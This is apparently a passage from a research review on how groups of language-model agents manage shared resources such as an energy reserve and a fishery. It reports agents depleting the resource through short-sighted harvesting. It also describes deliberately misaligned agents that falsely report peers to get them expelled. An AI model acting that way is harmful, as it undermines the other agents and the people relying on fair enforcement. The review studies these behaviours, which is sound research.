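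| Demand-to-yield ratio | Regeneration rate | Demand (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 11 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 11 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 1.2 | 0.900 | 16.2 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0. The last row separates the effect of regrowth speed from that of the ratio. A regeneration rate of about 0.9 was enough to preserve the reserve when the agents needed 11 kWh, but not when they needed 16.2. The gap in the latter case was also larger than in the slow-growing reserve with the same ratio, because both reserves started at the same size but peak regrowth fell short of the agents' need by 2.7 kWh per round instead of 1.83.

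At a ratio of 1.2 and a demand of 11 kWh, the average reserve fell below half of capacity between rounds 5 and 7, depending on the model. The decline then accelerated, because a smaller reserve regrows less while the agents' needs stay the same. The reserve practically emptied in 29 of the 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. At least 93% of each model's grid purchases came in the second half of the run.

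To preserve the reserve, each agent would have had to cut its use by only about 0.5 kWh a night, out of the 3 kWh it could do without. Contributing surplus electricity to the reserve would not have helped, because 5% is lost in transfer and the agent then lacks that electricity at night. Gemini's agents probably contributed some of their surplus, since they requested 1.48 times peak regrowth in the first 12 rounds, while agents that stored all their surplus would have needed only 1.11 times.

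Grok's agents made much larger cuts once the reserve was gone. From about round 14, the group was 11 kWh short every night, or about 110 kWh by the end, yet it bought only 28 kWh from the grid. The agents must have cut their use by most of the difference, about 2 kWh each per night, which is four times the cut that would have saved the reserve earlier.

Acting early may also have helped in the fishery where agents wrote their own laws. Rehm found that all seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds lasted to the end without starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. The sample is small, and the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

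More reasoning did not reliably prevent depletion. At a ratio of 1.2, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, a change small enough to be chance, and Grok's stayed at about 0.58. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes GPT-5.4 mini as a small, fast model for high-volume work, so larger models might manage the reserve better. Each of the 180 runs, including these checks, used four copies of the same model.

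### What patient and impatient optimisers would do

Under scarcity, a reserve might run out even if its users make the best possible choices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore calculated two benchmarks. In both, a kilowatt-hour from the grid costs an agent 1, and a kilowatt-hour switched off costs 0.5. A discount factor sets how much later costs count.

In the first benchmark, a planner chooses one policy for all four agents to minimise their combined cost. In the second, called open access, each agent minimises only its own cost, given what the others do. The name is slightly misleading, because no new agents join the four. In both benchmarks, a policy is three fixed fractions: how much surplus to contribute, how much flexible demand to switch off and how much of the remaining need to request.

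At a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks have a reserve gap of zero in every main condition. Depletion was therefore avoidable, and selfishness alone does not explain it. This agrees with the fish war finding that patient selfish users can preserve a stock. At 0.90, the planner still preserves the reserve in the main conditions, but selfish agents deplete it when the ratio is above 1.

A rough calculation shows why patience matters. At a ratio of 1.2, an agent that switches off 0.5 kWh a night loses 0.25 per round indefinitely. If it takes everything instead, it loses almost nothing for about 14 rounds, but then has to do without 2.75 kWh a night and loses about 1.4 per round if it switches off that much demand. If all four agents act alike, each loses less overall through restraint at any discount factor above about 0.88. A selfish agent has to be more patient than that, because it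 bears the full loss from its own restraint and shares the benefit with three others.

The selfish benchmark is only approximate. The search stopped when it found no change of policy that improved an agent's result by more than 5%, and the policies cannot respond to a falling reserve. The benchmark also assumes an unlimited future, while the experiment lasted 24 rounds. But the agents did not know when it would end, and they ran the reserve down too early for a last-minute rush to explain the result.

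### Why the agents look impatient

In the two main scarcity conditions, the gaps for GPT match those of selfish optimisers with a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92. The matching discount factor is between 0.90 and 0.91 for Gemini and close to 0.90 for Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave "like impatient optimisers", but add that this describes the path of the reserve and does not measure a discount factor inside the models.

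A much simpler rule produces the same path. Suppose every agent stores all its surplus and requests whatever it still lacks, without ever considering the state of the reserve. Applying the experiment's equations to this rule gives the gaps in the last column:

| Demand-to-yield ratio | Selfish optimisers, discount factor 0.95 | Selfish optimisers, discount factor 0.90 | Grok-4.3 | Store everything, request the rest |
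|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.58 |
| 1.2, fast regrowth and higher demand | 0 | 0.193 | 0.717 | 0.72 |

The rule fits Grok in every row. In the second and third rows, optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90 behave almost the same as agents following the rule, so the two cannot be distinguished by the reserve's path. The two differ in the last row, where Grok's agents depleted the reserve far more than those optimisers would. GPT and Gemini also had gaps above 0.6 in that row. So a discount factor of about 0.9 does not describe any of the three models across all the conditions.

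Economists face the same difficulty with people. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that choices alone do not reveal a discount factor, because different combinations of patience and preferences can produce identical behaviour. Researchers often assume a value such as 0.95. Observing how choices respond when only future payoffs change helps, but may still leave several possible discount factors. In the energy experiment, the regeneration rate changes future supply without changing tonight's needs. Grok's agents seem not to have responded to the rate, perhaps because they gave the future little weight or because they never worked out what slow regrowth would do.

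Uncertainty about when the run will end could also look like impatience. An agent that values every round equally, but thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last, chooses like one with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent may also see that the reserve is heading for collapse and still take its share because it expects the others to take theirs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all explain their results.

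Language models appear patient when asked directly about money. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire and found that models discounted delayed rewards at between a third and an eighth of the human rate. Step-by-step reasoning made a smaller model less patient and a larger one more patient. In another test, models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, when only the first would arrive before a deadline. The model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely chose the late payment about half the time. GPT-5.4 mini chose correctly in at least 95% of cases, yet its agents drained the energy reserve. Evidently, a model that can compare two dated payments will not necessarily protect a resource it shares with others.

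### How much does preservation under abundance prove?

When the ratio was 0.8, all three models preserved the reserve, but they did not need to hold back to do so. If every agent stores its surplus and requests all it lacks, the reserve stays above 40 kWh. An agent cannot request more than it lacks that night, so it cannot hoard shared energy. The condition is a useful control because it shows that the instructions alone do not make agents drain the reserve. It is weak evidence of cooperation, because an agent's interest hardly conflicts with the group's.

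The result at a ratio of 1.0 depends partly on when the experiment stopped. Under the same simple rule, the reserve ends round 24 at 29.6 kWh, just above half its capacity. By then wear has reduced peak regrowth to about 10.7 kWh, less than the 11 kWh the agents need. If the experiment continued, the reserve would fall below the halfway level in round 26 and eventually run out.

Abundance protects a resource less when users can take more than they need. In the most abundant setting of Rehm's fishery, where agents could save any surplus catch, the ratio was only 0.7, yet 27.5% of the groups without laws had no members left by the end. Gupta and colleagues also found that groups can still fail when regrowth is fast. The choice of language model explained 28% of the variation in survival time when the stock regrew fast, compared with 6% when it regrew slowly and most groups collapsed early.

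Some groups can cope with slow regrowth. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared people with language models in a shared apple orchard that suffered repeated disturbances. The language models used up the apples within 250 steps. People usually had apples left, whether or not they could communicate, so the researchers gave them a harder version with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps. People also coped well with almost all the disturbances in that version. The language models did not play it because they had already failed at the original regrowth rate.

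## Strategies written by language models in groups of up to 256

The agents in the energy experiment consulted a language model in every round, which becomes expensive in large groups. Willis and colleagues instead asked each model to write a complete strategy in advance and had the resulting programs play in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They had in mind AI assistants that act for different users, for example by sending requests to an online service that slows down for everyone when too many assistants use it heavily. These assistants don't know one another, and they act too often for their users to approve each step.

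### From a prompt to a program

A model read the rules of the game and described a strategy in words. The same model then translated the description into a Python program that used the stock and the game's history to select one of two actions. If a program crashed, the model rewrote it from the same description. Willis and colleagues kept programs that ran but had poor logic, because they wanted to measure what the models produced.

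The models were prompted to write either a Collective strategy, which puts the group first, or a Selfish one, which puts the player first. The Collective prompt was worded in four ways (altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial), as was the Selfish prompt (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish). For each model and game, each wording produced 128 strategies, making 512 per prompt. The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all lightweight and set to low reasoning effort. Larger models might write better strategies.

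In the resource game, the strategies that all three models wrote for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish ones than to those written for the other three Collective words. A quarter of the Collective set is therefore less cooperative than its label suggests.

To compare the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one through all 5,461 histories that can arise with three opponents in seven rounds. GPT's Collective strategies held back in 67% of these cases, Claude's in 51% and Gemini's in 33%. Their Selfish strategies held back in 15%, 28% and 12%, respectively. But three quarters of the cases concern the last round, because the number of possible histories quadruples with every round. Taking as much as possible in that round does the group no harm, so a low percentage is weak evidence of selfishness.

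### One defector in a small group and a large one

The stock starts at its carrying capacity, which is 4 units per player. With n players, a cooperator takes 1/(2n) of the current stock and a defector takes 1/n. If R is what remains, as a share of capacity, the stock at the start of the next round is

R + 2R(1 − R), or 1 if that is smaller.

Four players start with 16 units. If all of them hold back, each takes 2, and the remaining 8 units grow by 2 × 8 × (1 − 8/16) = 8, which refills the stock. If one defects and takes 4 while the others take 2, 6 units remain. They grow by 7.5, which brings the stock to 13.5, or 84% of capacity. In a group of 256, the stock starts at 1,024 units. If a single defector takes 4 instead of 2, the stock still recovers to about 1,022, or 99.8% of capacity.

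The table applies the rule to a player who defects in all 20 rounds while the others never defect. If nobody defected, each player would earn 40 units.

| Players | Stock after one round | Defector's total | Total for each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.4% | 46 | 23 |
| 16 | 96.7% | 75 | 37 |
| 64 | 99.2% | 79 | 39 |
| 256 | 99.8% | 80 | 40 |

A player who always defects earns 15% more in the group of four and nearly twice as much in the group of 256. Capacity grows with the group, so the difference comes from spreading the harm of one player's defection over more players, not from having more players compete for a fixed amount of the resource.

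A player gains by defecting, even in a group of four, if the others never react. A player that defects once gains 2 units immediately and loses about 0.7 units later, while the stock recovers. A self-interested player in a small group therefore has a reason to hold back only if other programs defect when the stock or the number of cooperators falls.

### Welfare as the selfish share rises

Willis and colleagues mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in every possible proportion and ran 200 random groups for each mix. They measured welfare on a scale from 0%, when everyone defects in the first round and immediately destroys the stock, to 100%, when everyone holds back for 19 rounds and defects in the last. If everyone holds back in all 20 rounds, welfare is 95%.

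Gemini's strategies did best in groups of four, where welfare was good for every mix, including all Selfish. In groups of 64, welfare reached only 50% even when all the strategies were Collective. Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups did well at every size. For both models, welfare fell as the Selfish share rose, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones when most strategies were Selfish. Claude's Selfish strategies harvested heavily at first but held back more in later rounds, probably because the stock was running low.

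Larger groups did worse partly because the mix of strategies varies less from one large group to another. The stock can survive only if at least two thirds of the players keep holding back. If a model produces slightly too few cooperative strategies, a small group will often still have enough cooperators by chance, but a large group almost never will. Suppose 60% of a model's strategies always hold back and the rest always defect. A random group of four then has enough cooperators 48% of the time, compared with about 15% for a group of 64 and under 2% for a group of 256. The same programs played at every group size, so the decline did not happen because players noticed that defecting had become more profitable, although some programs may use the number of players in their calculations.

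### Users who copy successful assistants

In a second experiment, each of 512 simulated users chooses a model and a prompt, and the assistant receives a random strategy from the matching set. The users play four games per generation in random groups, either always of 4 or always of 64. Each user then compares its earnings with those of one random other user and copies that user's model and prompt with probability

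1/(1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings)).

Earnings range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly they influence imitation. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful user half the time and a more successful one at most 73% of the time. Users occasionally switch model or prompt at random. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each group size, for 2,000 generations each time, and averaged the last 100 generations.

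| Setting | Groups of 4: users with a Collective prompt | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users with a Collective prompt | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (β = 1) | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Weaker influence of earnings (β = 0.25) | 61% | 83% | 36% | 24% |
| Stronger influence of earnings (β = 4) | 12% | 94% | 6% | 8% |
| 16 games per generation | 54% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

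A group with a welfare score of 15% harvests about 2.4 times the carrying capacity over 20 rounds, when it could harvest 10.5 times. Welfare also fell as groups grew in the other two games that Willis and colleagues tested. It fell from 65% to 4% in a public goods game, and from 57% to 23% in a collective-risk game, where half the group must contribute to avert a disaster.

Small groups succeeded more because of Gemini than because of Collective prompts. In the standard setting, 84% of users in groups of four ended up with Gemini, about half of them with a Selfish prompt. When earnings influenced imitation more strongly, 87% ended up with Gemini and a Selfish prompt, and welfare rose slightly. Gemini's Selfish strategies are much more likely than the other models' to begin by holding back, so they do little damage in small groups. In groups of 64, the most common choices were Claude and GPT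 with Selfish prompts.

Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective users survive in small groups because some groups contain only Collective users and do very well. If half the users are Collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, and almost never in groups of 64. But playing 16 games per generation instead of four should average out chance differences in group makeup, and it hardly changed the results. More likely, a player in a group of four has a real effect on its own stock and on how the other three programs respond.

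Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used the same method of turning words into code for a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players. In a population of 12 that started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar sees a tension with the results of Willis and colleagues and leaves open whether the size of the population or the way strategies spread explains it. The number of players in each game seems to matter more, because the groups of four did well even though they belonged to the same population of 512 as the groups of 64 and used the same imitation rule. With only two players, each can respond directly to the other.

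Cooperation was also fragile in two-player games. When two thirds of the population started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and switching costs, so real users may not copy success so readily. They present their results as a sign of where imitation leads, not as a forecast. Delegation also doesn't necessarily make matters worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that people are more successful in the collective-risk dilemma when they delegate their decisions, but warns that high inequality may discourage them from doing so.

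### Anonymity, two actions and 20 rounds

Each program in this game receives the number of other players that held back in the previous round, but not their identities. Programs can't communicate, punish a particular player or build a reputation. A program can retaliate only by defecting, which hurts cooperators as much as defectors. This setup suits assistants that share an online service, but it leaves out most of what sustained restraint in the communities and experiments described in earlier sections.

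Cooperators also cannot make up for a defector, because each player has only two actions. If one of four players takes 25% of a full stock, the other three could keep it full by taking 8.3% each, but players can take only 12.5% or 25%. The requirement that two thirds of players hold back depends on this restriction.

A 20-round game can end before an overused resource runs out. If 60% of players always hold back, the stock is falling toward zero, but about 5% of capacity is still left at the start of round 20. All players also know which round is the last, and nearly all the Selfish strategies defect in it, whereas users of a real service would seldom know when their interaction will end.

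### More agents on the same resource

Crowding adds a second problem. *Theory of Scene* examines it by raising the number of agents in GovSim from 5 to 100 while keeping the pool at 100 units. The agents, all copies of one Qwen model, choose their harvests directly and can't communicate. Six existing methods of prompting agents to reason had almost completely failed by 50 agents.

Many agents did not lower their demands as the group grew. Under two of the methods, agents calculated how much they could take while still letting the pool regrow, and arrived at half. That is correct for a single harvester, but they gave the same answer for larger groups. Under two other methods, agents expected the others to harvest heavily and tried to harvest before them. In groups of 100, more than a fifth of the agents under each of these four methods asked for at least half the pool.

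The researchers designed a seventh method themselves, in which agents work out how to divide the resource from the situation they all see. With this method, survival in the fishing and pasture versions stayed constant up to 20 agents, and with 50 agents the pool lasted more than half of the 12 rounds. At 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a unit each, but harvests must be whole numbers, so half the agents would have to take one unit and the rest nothing, without discussing who does which.

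This method also failed occasionally in groups of five. Agents harvested almost exactly the right amount for many rounds, then in one round divided the whole pool among themselves instead of the sustainable half. A program written in advance avoids such lapses if its logic is right.

Larger groups of language models also have trouble coordinating when nobody has a reason to cheat. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups tried to reach a common target and received feedback only about the group as a whole. Both people and models did worse in larger groups, but the models' performance often fell more. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. More people did this as groups grew, but no model ever did. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025)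 finds that the effect of group size in another coordination game is non-linear and differs between models. Results for groups of 4 and 64 may therefore be a poor guide to how groups of 16 behave.

### Reporting and removing rule-breakers

If agents can see how much each of the others takes, they can act against individuals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* describes a fishery in which 4 to 20 agents share a lake with up to 3,000 fish and a regeneration rate of 0.3. Each agent may catch up to 100 fish per round. The guidelines require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches. Any agent can report another for breaking them, and the penalty is permanent removal.

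Half the agents in each group are bad actors. Some are models that the researchers trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to fishing. Others are told to win at all costs, and some of these also get a hint or an explicit order to use reports against competitors.

The researchers compared five ways of handling reports. The simplest removes every agent that anyone reports. In the second, a small language model checks the accused agent's recent actions first. The third also removes the accuser if the check doesn't support the report.

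The last two give each agent a reputation. With v confirmed reports and f rejected ones, it is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + penalty).

An agent's reputation starts at 2/3. A check takes place only when the combined reputation of an agent's accusers reaches 2/3, so a newcomer's report is enough by itself. In one version, the penalty equals the number of false reports an agent has made, and two accurate reports make up for each false one. In the other, the penalty is 3 for the first false report, 6 more for the second, 9 more for the third and so on. An agent then needs 6 accurate reports to make up for one false report and 18 to make up for two.

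The scores below compare how well each method singles out rule-breakers with removing agents at random, which would score 1.

| What happens after a report | Bad actors from training | Told to win at all costs | Also given a hint to abuse reports | Told explicitly to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
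| Check, and remove false accusers | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with rising penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Immediate removal worked fairly well against the trained bad actors because most of the reports they made were accurate. An agent that wants more fish has a selfish reason to report heavy harvesters, since it benefits when they leave the lake. Agents told to win at all costs instead reported others indiscriminately. Under immediate removal, they got most of the agents expelled, which ended the fishery within three rounds.

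These scores measure which agents leave, not how many fish survive. Removing any agent, even one that did nothing wrong, reduces the total catch, much as the beam did in the simulated orchard. The guidelines also cover matters such as honesty and the treatment of fish, so an agent that breaks them has not necessarily overfished.

### Does enforcement still work in larger groups?

The trained bad actors made false reports at roughly the same rate in groups of 4 to 20 agents, although the estimates for the fishery are imprecise. This suggests that abuse does not get worse with group size, at least over this range. But the scores in the table combine all five group sizes, so they don't show whether removal is as accurate among 20 agents as among 4.

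Larger groups could be better at detecting rule-breakers, because everyone sees everyone's catch. If each well-behaved agent has a 5% chance of reporting a given offender in a round, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10% with two such agents and 40% with ten. That advantage depends on how many others each agent watches. In the rule-based version of Gupta and colleagues' fishery, each agent considers only one random other agent per round, so the average number of inspections an agent faces is the same in a group of any size. In simulations with 10 of these rule-based agents, cooperation faded once the researchers switched punishment off, so even a small group needed continued enforcement.

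The larger groups in the reporting experiment also have less time before overfishing exhausts the lake. The lake stays the same size, so its maximum sustainable yield of 225 fish per round allows 56 for each of 4 agents but only 11 for each of 20. If all agents catch the maximum of 100, 4 agents exhaust the lake in the 13th round and 20 agents exhaust it in the second. A reporting system that needs several rounds to identify the worst offenders could save the smaller fishery but be too late for the larger one, even if its assessment of each report were equally accurate in both.
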